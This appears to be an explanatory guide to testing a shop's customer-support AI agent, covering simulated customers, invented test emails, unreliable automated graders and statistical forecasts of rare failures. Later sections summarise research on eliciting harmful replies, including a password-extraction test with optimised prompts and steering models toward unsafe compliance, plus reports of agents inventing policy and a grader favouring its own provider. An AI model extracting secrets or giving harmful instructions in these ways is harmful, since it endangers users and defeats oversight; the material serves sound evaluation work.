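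The simulated customers were too helpful. Only 1% of the messages GPT-4o wrote as a customer were short, compared with 29% of people's, and 49% were polite, compared with 15%. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, a simulated customer opens with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a real one writes, "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah." Four models trained to imitate users or characters did not solve the problem. Agents succeeded less often with them than with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the role-play instructions.

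Seshadri and colleagues first tested how much the choice of simulator matters. With GPT-4o as the agent on all the retail tasks, the success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that tested two versions of its agent with different simulators could easily mistake this 9-point gap for an improvement in the agent.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the retail tasks. The team chose three tasks at each of six levels of difficulty, from tasks the agent had failed in all five simulated runs to tasks it had passed in all five. The average simulated success rate was therefore 50%, compared with 45.2% with US participants. The differences were larger at some levels of difficulty. On the hardest tasks, where the simulated success rate was zero, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time with US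 participants. On tasks with a simulated rate of 60%, it succeeded 39.0% of the time.

Both teams found that simulated customers were too polite and that the agent looked better with them, on average, than with real customers. They disagree about the hardest tasks. Zhou and colleagues describe simulation as an "easy mode", but Seshadri and colleagues found that it made these tasks harder than they were with real customers.

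Part of that difference may come from how Seshadri and colleagues chose their tasks. An agent that passes a task 20% of the time has a one-in-three chance of failing five runs in a row. A group of tasks with no successes will therefore include some that the agent failed through bad luck, and their scores would rise in a new test even with the same simulator. Luck is a less convincing explanation for the moderate tasks. The simulated average over all retail tasks was about 68%, so tasks that scored 60% should have risen slightly on a retest, not fallen to 39%. With only three tasks at each level, neither result is precise.

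The studies also differ on whether better instructions help. When Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to behave more like the people in their study, some habits improved, but its overall similarity to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a 100-point index. Seshadri and colleagues found that asking simulators to be less polite reduced error for some of the groups the simulators had represented worst.

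A shop needs to know why conversations fail as well as how often. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. The agent alone caused 49% of the failures with simulated customers, but only 24% of those with people. With people, the most common cause was the customer, who might misunderstand the task or complete only part of it. A shop that tests only with simulated customers will spend its time correcting the agent's tool use and learn little about how the agent handles a confused customer.

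The agent also succeeded much less often for some customers than for others. Among US participants, it succeeded on 50.6% of tasks for speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% for speakers of African American Vernacular English. For speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over, the rate was 33.4%. Differences between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. An adversarial test set written in one tidy style could miss a failure that affects a whole group of customers.

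The participants in both studies were playing a part, and a person who has actually lost money on a blender may behave differently from them. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulators for broad comparisons and having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, to check that the same agent still performs better. The shop could ask employees from outside the support team to play the customer in 30 of its invented cases.

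### Why 12 failures in 100 invented emails is not a 12% failure rate

Suppose the shop's staff write 100 emails, 20 from each of the five sources, and the agent gets 12 wrong. The staff chose these emails for being difficult, so the 12% failure rate can be correct even though the agent got only 2% of the past set wrong. The past set suggests about 60 wrong decisions a month, while a 12% failure rate on real mail would mean 360.

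Staff also chose how many emails to write from each source, and that choice alone can change the total. The table shows the expected results for the same agent if they had written 60 emails from one source and 10 from each of the others.

| Source | Failures in the actual set | If 60 emails involved record problems | If 60 emails were manipulative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combined rules | 2 of 20 | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
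| One changed fact | 1 of 20 | 0.5 of 10 | 0.5 of 10 |
| Missing or contradictory records | 6 of 20 | 18 of 60 | 3 of 10 |
| Outside every rule | 3 of 20 | 1.5 of 10 | 1.5 of 10 |
| Manipulation | 0 of 20 | 0 of 10 | 0 of 60 |
| All 100 emails | 12% | 21% | 6% |

To get the failure rate on real mail, the shop would have to multiply each kind of email's failure rate by its share of the mail and add up the results. Suppose emails with contradictory or missing records make up 0.4% of the mail, or 12 a month. If the agent got 30% of them wrong, it would make three or four such errors a month, about 0.12% of all mail. However, the 30% comes from 20 emails that someone wrote to be tricky, and real emails with record problems may be easier. The sum also leaves out every kind of email that nobody thought of.

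A confidence interval doesn't fix this. For 12 failures in 100 emails, Wilson's method gives a range of 7% to 20%, but that range accounts only for chance in random sampling, and these emails aren't a random sample of the shop's mail. For the same reason, a perfect score on 100 invented emails doesn't put an upper bound of 3% on the error rate, as a perfect score on 100 random emails would.

If staff have carefully checked what the right decision is, a single wrong refund in a test shows that the agent can make that mistake. For a serious error, this may be enough to act on. For example, the shop can use ordinary code to cap refunds without knowing how often customers would trigger the mistake.

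Failures also give staff something to search for in real mail. If the agent mishandles the missing toaster return, they can check the 9,000 archived emails for other customers whose returns had no record. Finding six in three months of real mail would mean about two a month. Staff can also use the invented set to compare versions of the agent, but they should keep some cases hidden from whoever is repairing it. A new version that fails 5 of the 100 cases instead of 12 has probably improved on cases like these, but it hasn't necessarily cut its errors on real mail by more than half.

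### Judging coverage when nobody can list the missing cases

Staff can at least check that every rule, every tool and every type of serious error appears in several cases. If no email in the set could lead the agent to reveal another customer's address, staff can easily notice this and add some that could. But staff won't find situations for which the shop has no rule or tool from these lists. The method used by Nakash and colleagues has the same limitation, because it counts how many benchmark tasks from a fixed list the agent can fail, so it can't be used to find tasks the list lacks.

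When new cases stop revealing new failures, a different way of searching may still find some. In experiments by Nakash and colleagues, running more complete conversations soon stopped adding many new failing tasks, but steered branches from those conversations continued to reveal more.

Two people who write test cases separately can estimate how many kinds of failure they have both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals. For example, the first writer might find 12 kinds of email that the agent gets wrong and the second might find 10, with 6 on both lists. The second writer has then found half of the first writer's 12. If the second writer's 10 are also half of all the kinds the agent gets wrong, the total is 20. Together the two have found 16, so about four remain.

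This estimate is usually too low, because people tend to think of the same obvious cases and overlook the same obscure ones. Cases written by two copies of one language model would overlap even more. The second writer should be as different from the first as possible, such as someone from the warehouse instead of another member of the support team.

The shop can also test how well the writers anticipate novel emails, using the 24 kinds of email that appeared only once in the past set as stand-ins. Before showing the writers any of the 400 emails, staff ask them to invent cases using only the shop's rules and product list. Staff then count how many of the 24 emails the writers anticipated. An email counts as anticipated if the right decision on an invented case would also have settled the real one.

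If the writers anticipated 9 of the 24, they would have covered about 38% of such mail, with a plausible range of 21% to 57%. At 180 novel emails a month, roughly 110 would still be of kinds the writers hadn't anticipated. Unlike the 12 failures in 100, this percentage is an estimate about real mail, because the 24 emails came from customers rather than the writers. The shop can also use it to compare a language model with its own staff as a source of test cases. The estimate holds only while novel mail keeps coming from the same mix, so it can't show whether the writers would have anticipated the first email about next month's website fault.

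## Grading decisions that have no known right answer

Someone has to know the right decisions to count an agent's mistakes. Staff worked these out for the shop's 400 past emails, but a novel email may have no known right answer, because there is no earlier decision to copy and the shop's rules may conflict or not cover the request. For example, a customer returning a gift after six weeks could be in time under the rule for gifts but too late under the rule for vouchers.

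An old human reply can also be a poor guide. The person who wrote it may have made a mistake, or may have phoned the warehouse and learned something that isn't in any record the agent can open. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues, 2026) reports on T-Tech, which runs a support agent for a referral program. About a quarter of the factual claims in human operators' replies there were not fully supported by the sources available to the agent. If staff graded the agent against such replies, it would lose marks for leaving out facts it couldn't have known and gain marks for guessing them.

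### Disagreement over ambiguous return rules

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) presents a test made entirely of cases with several defensible outcomes. A language model searched Amazon's return policy for ambiguous passages, and two people checked what it found. For example, Amazon asks customers to return most items in original or unused condition but doesn't define "unused". Another model then wrote return requests whose outcomes depended on these passages. In one, a customer whom Amazon has warned about frequent returns wants to send back headphones tested for two hours, a charger used once and an unopened laptop cover.

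The team kept 40 requests and paired each with 10 customer personalities, for 400 scenarios. Four models played the support agent, and a simulated customer argued the case. The seven possible outcomes included a full refund, a partial refund, a refusal and a handover to a person.

All four models reached the same outcome in only 4.2% of the scenarios, and in 13.3% each reached a different one. The models' outcomes also varied between runs. When the team ran 98 scenarios three times, two runs agreed 69.5% of the time for GPT-4.1 and 28.6% for GPT-OSS-120B. Some of that variation came from the simulated customer, whose messages also changed between runs.

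People found the requests ambiguous too. Annotators who read 10 of them alongside the policy marked an average of 4.1 outcomes per request as plausible. They disagreed about at least one outcome for nine of the 10 requests.

These figures don't show how often ordinary return requests are ambiguous. Borkakoty and colleagues chose 35 of the 40 requests because a model had given different answers to them in a trial, so disagreement was likely.

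In a follow-up on 80 scenarios, the agents received a clarified version of the policy, and an automated grader's score for following the policy rose by 0.26 points on a five-point scale. The gain is modest, but it suggests that if the shop runs its agent five times on a novel email and gets three different decisions, a manager should probably write a rule for that case. Five identical decisions are weaker evidence, because the agent may misread the rules the same way every time.

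### Grading without an answer key

Even when staff can't name the right decision, they can usually describe some of its features. One example is the invented email from a customer who received a mixer as a present six weeks ago. An aunt had paid for it with a voucher.

The easiest thing to check is the shop's records after the agent has finished. Whatever the right decision is, there should be at most one refund, it should not exceed the price of the mixer, and it should match what the reply told the customer. Ordinary code can check the first two conditions.

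However, records don't show mistakes the agent made along the way. *CXBENCH* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 120 customer-service tasks in regulated fields such as banking and insurance. In one task, a customer disputes a payment by phone, and the bank has to explain that it needs written confirmation and where to send it. An agent that leaves this out can file the same dispute as one that doesn't. Of 840 runs, 69.3% produced the right records, but only 13.8% also met every requirement for how the agent should handle the task.

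The team wrote these requirements as "rule cards". Each card names a regulation, the situations it applies to, what the agent must do, and what evidence of this should appear in the conversation. Code checked the order of steps and the agent's permissions, while a language model checked what the agent had told the customer. A run failed if the agent missed even one requirement, however minor, so the gap would probably be smaller for a kitchen shop with fewer legal duties. An expert reviewed 120 runs and agreed with the language model on 83 of the 87 it had marked as failed, but on only 23 of the 33 it had passed. The team had used those runs to refine the grader, so it may be less accurate on new ones.

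A grader can also split a reply into factual claims and check each against the rules and records. At T-Tech, an agent based on GPT-5.2 did this for old operator replies. It noted the source of each supported claim and sorted the unsupported claims by what was missing, such as a rule or a customer record. This check could have caught Cursor's invented login policy, because a grader with access to the company's real policies would have found no such rule.

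Checking a reply's claims doesn't reveal what the reply leaves out. A reply that says only "Thank you for your email" contains no false claims but doesn't help the customer. Stoianov and colleagues found a trade-off when they trained agents with different rewards. An agent rewarded only for supported claims addressed the customer's need in 62% of cases, compared with 87% for an agent rewarded only for covering the verified points in operators' replies. But the second agent's answers contained unsupported statements or broke a rule 77% of the time, compared with 25% for the first.

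Staff can also list things that no acceptable decision would include. In the mixer case, the agent must not pay out the voucher in cash or tell the customer what the aunt spent. Many of these prohibitions, such as never revealing another customer's address, apply to every email, including ones nobody foresaw. An agent that follows them all may still make a poor decision, but it will avoid some of the most serious errors.

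For many novel emails, staff can accept several decisions, such as asking for the gift receipt, offering an exchange or handing the email over to a person. They should list the acceptable decisions before reading the agent's reply, because a fluent reply can make a doubtful decision look reasonable. A handover will be acceptable in nearly every unclear case, so an agent that handed over everything would get a nearly perfect score on these cases. The shop therefore has to report the share of handovers along with the score.

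Some decisions still need human judgment, and two people should judge them separately. A yes-or-no question, such as "Would you send this reply?", works better than a fine scale. When annotators for *DRIP-R* scored conversations from 1 to 5, they gave the same score only 23% of the time, though their scores were within one point 72% of the time. If the two judges disagree, a third person can decide and check whether the rule needs rewriting. High agreement doesn't prove that the judges are accurate, because two people who approve every reply will always agree without catching any errors.

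### Meta's measurement system for business agents

A bad reply may also be the company's fault. Suppose a customer asks whether a blender jug is safe in the microwave, and the shop's product pages don't cover this. If the agent admits that it doesn't know and hands the email over, the shop needs to improve its pages, not the agent. If the agent answers "yes" anyway, the shop needs to fix both the pages and the agent.

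*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (Luo and Gao, 2026) describes how Meta separates these faults. Meta's agents answer customers on behalf of many businesses, each with its own catalogue, prices and procedures, so a statement that is true for one business can be false for another. Several language models grade the agent's work, and each checks a conversation for one kind of fault. One checks for false statements, another checks whether the agent followed the business's procedure, and another checks whether necessary information was missing. All the graders use the same version of the business's facts.

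Fixed rules then combine the answers into one of seven results. Two are for requests that were fully or partly resolved, two are for invalid or unfinished conversations that the agent handled correctly, and three are for failures caused by the agent, by missing information, or by both. Meta reports the share of conversations without an agent fault separately from the share without missing information.

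Human reviewers check the graders' work. The first reviewer judges a conversation without seeing the grader's verdict. If the reviewer and the grader disagree, a more skilled reviewer sees both verdicts and the grader's reasoning and makes the final decision. Meta's best reviewers then audit a sample of these decisions.

Luo and Gao use such audits to calculate the net detection rate, which statisticians call Youden's J. It is the share of errors the grader flags (the true-positive rate) minus the share of correct decisions it flags (the false-positive rate). A perfect grader scores 1, while one that approves everything scores 0, even if it is right about 99% of decisions because only 1% are wrong.

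Meta had used its graders for more than a year before it first measured them this way. Their net detection rate for agent faults was −0.022, no better than chance, although the usual measures for each component had looked acceptable. For missing information, the rate was 0.299. By the final audit, the rates had risen to 0.550 for agent faults and 0.686 for missing information, compared with 0.611 and 0.553 for the human reviewers. For two agents, people and graders together judged task completion correctly about 82% of the time, compared with 68% to 76% for either alone.

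These results don't show what caused the improvement, because Meta changed its graders, guidelines, reviewer training and audit samples during the same period and had no comparison group. The paper gives no confidence intervals for the differences between people and graders, and the reviewed labels used as the truth also needed correcting. In a longer series of measurements for one agent, the improvement stopped after about four and a half months. The initial score of −0.022 is still a useful warning, because a shop that never audits its grader wouldn't notice such a failure.

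### Why most flags are wrong when errors are rare

A grader with a good net detection rate can still produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 1% of the agent's decisions are wrong, and the grader flags 80% of the wrong decisions and 3% of the correct ones. Its net detection rate is 0.77, higher than any of Meta's, but about 79% of its flags are false alarms.

| In a month of 3,000 emails | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
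|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Correct decisions | 89 | 2,881 | 2,970 |
| All decisions | 113 | 2,887 | 3,000 |

The grader reports an error rate of 3.8%, almost four times the true rate, and only 24 of its 113 flags, about one in five, are right.

MagicSchool, which makes AI tools for teachers, had this problem on a much larger scale. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes 2.5 million gradings over six months, with about 140,000 failures. A second language model did not confirm 94% of those failures. After a supplier updated the model behind one grader, the pass rate for factual accuracy fell from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product hadn't become less accurate.

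The company reduced false alarms by choosing a suitable model for each grader, rewriting the instructions so that only clear and significant errors would fail, and often requiring several runs of the grader to agree before raising a flag. On 2,482 test cases, the number of flags fell from 4,002 to 88, while correct flags rose from 24 to 43. The new graders also caught all 570 severe failures that the team had invented to test them. Those failures were deliberately obvious, so the result doesn't show how many subtle errors the graders now miss.

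Requiring all runs to agree before flagging an error can miss real errors. If the shop's grader catches 80% of errors in one run and the runs are independent, three runs will all flag only 51% of them. Runs of the same model are rarely independent, so requiring agreement would miss fewer errors than this, but it would also remove fewer false alarms.

### Correcting the reported error rate

If the shop knows how often its grader is wrong, it can work back from the reported error rate to the true one. Let e be the true error rate, t the grader's true-positive rate and f its false-positive rate. Flags come from both wrong and correct decisions:

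reported rate = t × e + f × (1 − e) = f + (t − f) × e

Solving for e gives

e = (reported rate − f) / (t − f)

The denominator is the net detection rate, which is 0.77 in the example. Subtracting 3% from 3.77% leaves 0.77%, and dividing that by 0.77 gives the true rate of 1%.

The correction removes the bias but increases the uncertainty. Suppose the grader flags 38 of 1,000 emails. The Wilson interval for the reported rate is 2.8% to 5.2%. Correcting both ends gives −0.3% to 2.8%. A negative error rate is impossible, so the agent could be making anywhere from no errors to about 85 a month.

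Even this range assumes that the shop knows t and f exactly, when in practice it has to estimate them from decisions that people have checked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, include this uncertainty in the standard error. In the notation used here, it is

√[r(1 − r)/n + (1 − e)² × f(1 − f)/c + e² × t(1 − t)/w] / (t − f)

where r is the reported rate, n is the number of graded emails, and c and w are the numbers of correct and wrong decisions that people have checked. If the shop uses its past set, c is 392 and w is 8. Even with all 9,000 archived emails graded, the estimate would be 1% plus or minus about 2.3 percentage points. Almost all of that margin comes from the uncertainty about f, so grading more emails would barely narrow it.

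The shop would do better to ignore the grader and count errors by hand. If people checked 400 random decisions and found four errors, the Wilson interval for the error rate would be 0.4% to 2.5%. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for when a grader gives a more precise estimate than the same number of human checks alone. When the error rate is 1%, a grader that is equally accurate on right and wrong decisions must be about 99% accurate to meet this condition. It can be much less accurate when about half the decisions are wrong.

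The shop faces similar difficulties if it only wants to show that the error rate is below some limit. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) converts that limit into a limit on the share of emails flagged. At a 2% error rate, the example grader would flag 4.54% of emails. To be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 2%, the shop could allow at most 34 flags in 1,000 emails, even if it knew t and f exactly. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would get about 38 flags on average, so it would pass only about 30% of the time.

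A correction for one version of the agent may also be wrong for the next. Suppose a new model writes more convincing replies, and the grader now wrongly flags 2% of correct decisions instead of 3%. If the true error rate is still 1%, the old correction estimates it at −0.3%, and the new version looks flawless. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large shifts of this kind when language models graded answers to biology questions. One grader had a net detection rate of 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on another's. Using the same correction for both models can even reverse their ranking, and the confidence interval can appear to rule out the right answer.

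Novel emails make this worse because the shop measures t and f mainly on emails with known answers. It could check the grader on the 24 kinds of email seen only once, but the agent decided all 24 correctly, so there are no errors for the grader to catch. Staff could write a wrong reply to each one and count how many the grader flags, though real errors may be harder to spot.

A grader is more useful for deciding what people should read. In the month shown in the table, staff could read the 113 flagged decisions in under four hours and find 24 of the 30 errors. They could then check a random 400 of the 2,887 decisions that the grader passed. If they found no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate among passed decisions would be 0.75%, or about 22 errors. The shop could then estimate the total error rate at between 0.8% and 1.5% without knowing t or f.

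### When graders mislead a release decision

Companies often choose between versions of an agent by running each with simulated customers and releasing the version an automated grader scores higher. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026) tested this method in *GAUGE* on 25 agents built from 14 models by six providers. They used retail and airline tasks with known correct results, taken from the successor to *τ-bench*, so they could compare the grader's scores with actual success.

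The grader's ranking of all 25 agents was very close to the true one (correlation 0.94). But when two agents' success rates were less than 10 percentage points apart, the grader ranked the worse agent higher in 31% of pairs (95% interval about 12% to 50%), compared with less than 1% when the gap was wide. A shop deciding whether to release a small revision is usually comparing two similar agents, so the high overall correlation offers little reassurance.

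Averaging the scores of four graders didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. Making no choice when the difference in scores was within the range expected from chance cut the error rate on the remaining pairs to about 15%. Bodhwani and colleagues also found that Claude Opus 4.8 favoured agents based on Claude models by 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, relative to GPT-5.5. A shop that sets a minimum score for release should therefore check it with a grader from a different provider than its agent's.

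Asking whether the customer seems satisfied is even less reliable. Three people rated 150 of the conversations without knowing whether the agent had completed the task. The agent had failed in 23 of the 40 they rated satisfactory (57.5%), nearly the same rate as in all 150 (57.3%), so a good rating gave no information about success. The raters were reading other people's conversations, but real customers can make the same mistake, as Jake Moffatt did when he trusted Air Canada's chatbot.

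A grader that was given only the messages and rated satisfaction did little better than chance. A grader that was given the customer's goal and the agent's tool calls, and was told to check policy and results, did much better. Of the conversations it accepted, 20% had failed, compared with 40.2% of all conversations in that larger set. The two graders had different instructions as well as different evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from each.

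The shop can't repeat this audit on emails that have no known right answer, but it can run both versions on the same novel emails and pick out those where their decisions differ. Two people then choose the better decision in each pair, without knowing which version made it. If the versions differ on 60 emails, they have 120 replies to read. For some pairs, the shop will probably need a new rule before it can call either decision right.

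## Estimating failures too rare for ordinary tests

A failure can be rare because the emails that trigger it are rare, or because the agent only occasionally gets them wrong. Suppose one email in 1,000 asks about shipping a blender to Norway, and the agent always promises free delivery, which the shop doesn't offer. Suppose another 5% of emails concern orders paid with two cards, and the agent refunds the wrong card in one run out of 50. Each fault would cause about three serious errors a month, and each has a two-in-three chance of not appearing when the agent is run once on each of 400 random emails.

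Running the same 400 emails through the agent many times would soon reveal the refund fault, because about 20 of them concern two cards, but it would reveal the false promise only if one of the emails mentioned Norway.

### A failure probability for each email

An email's failure probability is the chance that the agent makes a serious error on it in any one run. If the shop runs the agent on an email 500 times and it makes a serious error in ten of those runs, the estimate is 2%. The agent's error rate is the average failure probability over all incoming mail.

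A single pass or fail result leaves out most of this information. If ten of the 400 emails each had a 5% probability of failure, the agent would still get all ten right 60% of the time, and the shop would then see the same clean result as with a much safer agent. Yet those failure probabilities imply about 45 serious errors a year.

Testing only one reply per request can miss harmful replies that appear when the model answers the same request many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but when they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of them. Llama-3.1-8B also looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but it did worse with 1,000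 replies per request.

An estimated failure probability applies only to the exact wording tested. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Qwen2.5-7B was 0.02% with the original wording and 45% with the worst rewording. Two customers who describe the same problem differently could therefore face very different risks, so the shop should also test rewordings of its most failure-prone emails.

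Running 400 emails 500 times each produces 200,000 decisions to grade, far too many for people to read. An automated grader that wrongly flags 3% of correct decisions would make every email appear to fail about 3% of the time. The method works best for errors that ordinary code can recognise, such as a refund larger than the order. For other errors, people would have to confirm the flags.

### Forecasting from the ten worst results

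*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses failure probabilities from a small test to forecast failures across far more queries. The team, mostly from Anthropic, relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

The first step is to measure the failure probability p of each test query. The next is to convert it to a score:

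ψ = −ln(−ln p)

A failure probability of 0.5% has a score of −1.67, 5% has a score of −1.10, and 50% has a score of 0.37. Scores have no upper limit, so a straight line can extend upwards without implying a probability above 100%.

Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many random values follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the one called the Gumbel distribution. They justify this partly by analogy with the way language models improve predictably with more training, which makes it a plausible assumption but not a proven one. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, the assumption implies that its logarithm falls along a straight line at high scores:

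ln S(ψ) = aψ + b

They fit this line to the ten highest scores. In a test of m queries, the highest score has an estimated S of 1/m, the second highest 2/m, and so on. Ordinary least squares then gives the slope a, which is negative, and the intercept b.

To forecast the worst of n queries, they look for the score that only one query in n exceeds. Setting S to 1/n and solving gives

ψ(n) = −(ln n + b)/a

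The last step converts this score back into a failure probability:

p(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n)))

The team tested the method on queries seeking instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast results for at least 10,000. For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores, rather than a line to the ten highest. The table converts the reported average errors from a logarithmic scale into factors.

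| What the team forecast | Typical error, line through the top ten | Typical error, bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Highest failure probability of any query | Factor of 50 | Factor of 250 |
| Share of queries with a failure probability above a threshold | Factor of 6 to 7 | Factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 test queries) | Factor of 20 | Factor of 300 |

A forecast within a factor of 50 can still be useful because many of the probabilities were extremely small. For most of these tests, the team calculated the chance that a model would write one exact sentence, which is quick to compute but ignores every other wording of the same instructions. The forecasts of the highest failure probability were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look safer than it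 is.

A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku is closer to what the shop would do. The team sampled 100 to 500 replies to each query and counted how many contained a key piece of the instructions. The resulting forecasts of the highest failure probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5. They were right 75% of the time about whether that probability would exceed 50%.

### From 400 emails to a year's mail

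The shop could use the same steps to go from 400 emails to the 36,000 it receives in a year. That is a factor of 90, within the range that Jones and colleagues tested.

Suppose the worst of the 400 emails has a failure probability of 5%, the tenth worst has 0.5%, and all ten scores lie on a straight line. The slope a is then −4.04 and the intercept b is −10.42. The natural logarithm of 36,000 is 10.49, so the forecast score is 0.017, or a failure probability of 37%. The shop should expect about one email a year on which the agent is at least 37% likely to make a serious error.

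The ten failure probabilities add up to about 0.16. An agent with these probabilities would have an 85% chance of getting through the 400 emails once without a serious error, as the shop's agent did. At the same rate, it would make about 14 serious errors in a year. Extending the line raises the estimate to about 21, because a year's mail would include about 90 emails that are riskier than the worst of the 400.

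These forecasts depend heavily on a few emails. If the worst email had a failure probability of 3% and the tenth worst stayed at 0.5%, the forecast for the year's worst would be 21%. If the worst email had a failure probability of 8% instead, the forecast would be 55%. Another random sample of 400 emails could easily produce either result. Running the top ten emails several thousand more times would measure their failure probabilities more accurately, but it wouldn't show whether the shop had drawn an unusually easy or difficult sample.

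Picking the highest of 400 noisy measurements also tends to select emails that failed more often than usual by chance. The shop should therefore test those emails again and fit the line only to the new results.

### When the tail has a different shape

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when this kind of forecast goes wrong. The method works only if the highest scores follow a straight line and the test sample contains the types of query that will cause the worst failures later.

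Even when both conditions hold, the forecast is too high on average, partly because chance scatter in the ten scores tends to make the fitted line too shallow. For a forecast covering about 100 times as many queries as the test, the average excess in the score is about 1.5 divided by the steepness of the line. For the shop, that is 1.5/4.04, or 0.37. Subtracting this from the forecast score would lower the forecast for the year's worst email from 37% to about 24%. Schwarzer and Niekum confirmed the size of this bias in a million simulated trials at each of several forecast lengths.

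If the true relationship curves, the forecast is too high when very high scores are rarer than a straight line implies, and can be too low when they are more common.

For real data, they scored the public WildChat conversations and used samples of 5,000 to forecast the highest score among 50,000. On average, the forecasts were too high for four measures, including reply length and toxicity, and too low for a fifth, which added up how improbable each word of a reply was according to a model. For three of the first four, the likely cause was an upper limit on the score, which a straight-line forecast ignores. A correction that works for one measure can therefore fail for another. None of these measures was a failure rate for customer email, so the results don't show whether the shop's forecast would be too high or too low.

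### Why a missing kind of email can't be forecast

The largest underestimates occur when a rare and risky type of query is absent from the test. If such a type makes up a share ε of all queries, the chance that m test queries miss it and N later queries include it is

(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

Suppose one email in 2,000 is of a kind the agent nearly always gets wrong. A year's mail would include about 18 of these, but there is an 82% chance that the shop's 400 emails contain none. In that case, the line through the top ten would describe only the other emails.

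Schwarzer and Niekum reproduced this problem with a small language model, Qwen3-0.6B, told to keep a password secret. Most attempts to extract the password were moderately effective, but a few contained text that a program had optimised to make the model reveal it. These were so rare that most test samples included none. In one example, the most effective attempt was forecast to have a 35% chance of success, but its actual chance was 93%.

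Two shops could have identical results on 400 emails even if only one of them will later receive a dangerous kind of email that hasn't appeared yet. Any method that uses only those results has to give both shops the same forecast. Fitting a different curve or adjusting the forecast by the average size of past errors doesn't change that.

Some emails of new kinds will be no riskier than the 24 that appeared once in the past set, and the line may describe those well enough. It can't predict a fault without precedent, like Cursor's logouts. An estimated 6% of the shop's mail will be of new kinds, but this figure doesn't measure how often the agent will fail on those emails. Jones and colleagues also assumed that test queries and later queries come from the same mix, and did not study what happens when the mix changes.

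Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast. In the password test, this cut the squared forecast error about 60-fold. In three runs with the larger Qwen3-8B, the improvement was only about 1.4-fold. A shop that rents its model from a supplier usually can't retrain it this way, and the training needs examples of the rare failure, which the shop doesn't have.

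### Checking suspicious emails more often

When staff can check only part of the mail, they can concentrate on emails that look risky and correct for this afterwards. Suppose the shop has a month's log of 3,000 unchecked emails, and an automated grader has flagged 300. Staff check all 300 and find 6 errors. They also check a random 270 of the other 2,700 and find 1 error.

Dividing 7 errors by 570 checked emails would give an error rate of 1.2%, which is too high because staff checked so many suspicious emails. Instead, they should give each error a weight equal to one divided by the chance that they would check that email. A flagged email was certain to be checked, so its weight is 1. An unflagged email had a one-in-ten chance, so its weight is 10. The estimate is

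6 × 1 + 1 × 10 = 16 errors, or about 0.5% of the mail

Most of the uncertainty comes from the single unflagged error. The estimate would have been 6 if the random 270 had contained no errors, and 26 if they had contained two. A 95% interval for the total runs from 7 to about 60.

Checking every flagged email is a good way to find errors, but a random sample can sometimes give a more precise estimate of how many there are. If the true total is 16, a random sample of 570 emails would contain only about three errors on average. The resulting estimate would still be slightly more precise, typically off by about 8, compared with 9.5 for the weighted check. The weighted check is less precise because ten of the 16 errors are in unflagged emails, and it leaves a larger share of those unread. If a better grader flagged 13 of the 16, the weighted check would typically be off by about 5. With the existing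 grader, checking another 270 unflagged emails would reduce the figure from 9.5 to about 6.

The calculation works only if every email had a known, nonzero chance of being checked. If staff read only the flagged emails, they can't estimate how many errors are among the rest, however they weight the results. They also have to choose the unflagged emails at random rather than pick ones that look interesting.

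### Measuring rare replies with fewer runs

Importance sampling uses the same weighting for a language model's replies. Evaluators sample from an altered model that fails more often and then give each failure less weight. If the altered model is 100 times as likely as the original to write a particular harmful reply, that reply counts as one hundredth of a failure. For k replies, the estimate is

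(1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x)/Q(x)

Here, h(x) is 1 if reply x is harmful and 0 otherwise, and P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models write exactly that reply.

Angell and colleagues create the altered model by adding a pattern to the original's internal activity that makes harmful replies more likely. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to produce matching estimates. For example, 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's internal workings, and the altered model must be able to produce every reply the original could. They tested single replies, not conversations in which an agent also uses tools.

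In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts* (2026), Pernice and Aranguri also use a less safe version of the model, but they blend it with the original in varying proportions. They measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request, starting with blends that comply often. The logarithm of this rate falls roughly linearly as the original model's share increases, so they extend the line to estimate the rate for the original alone.

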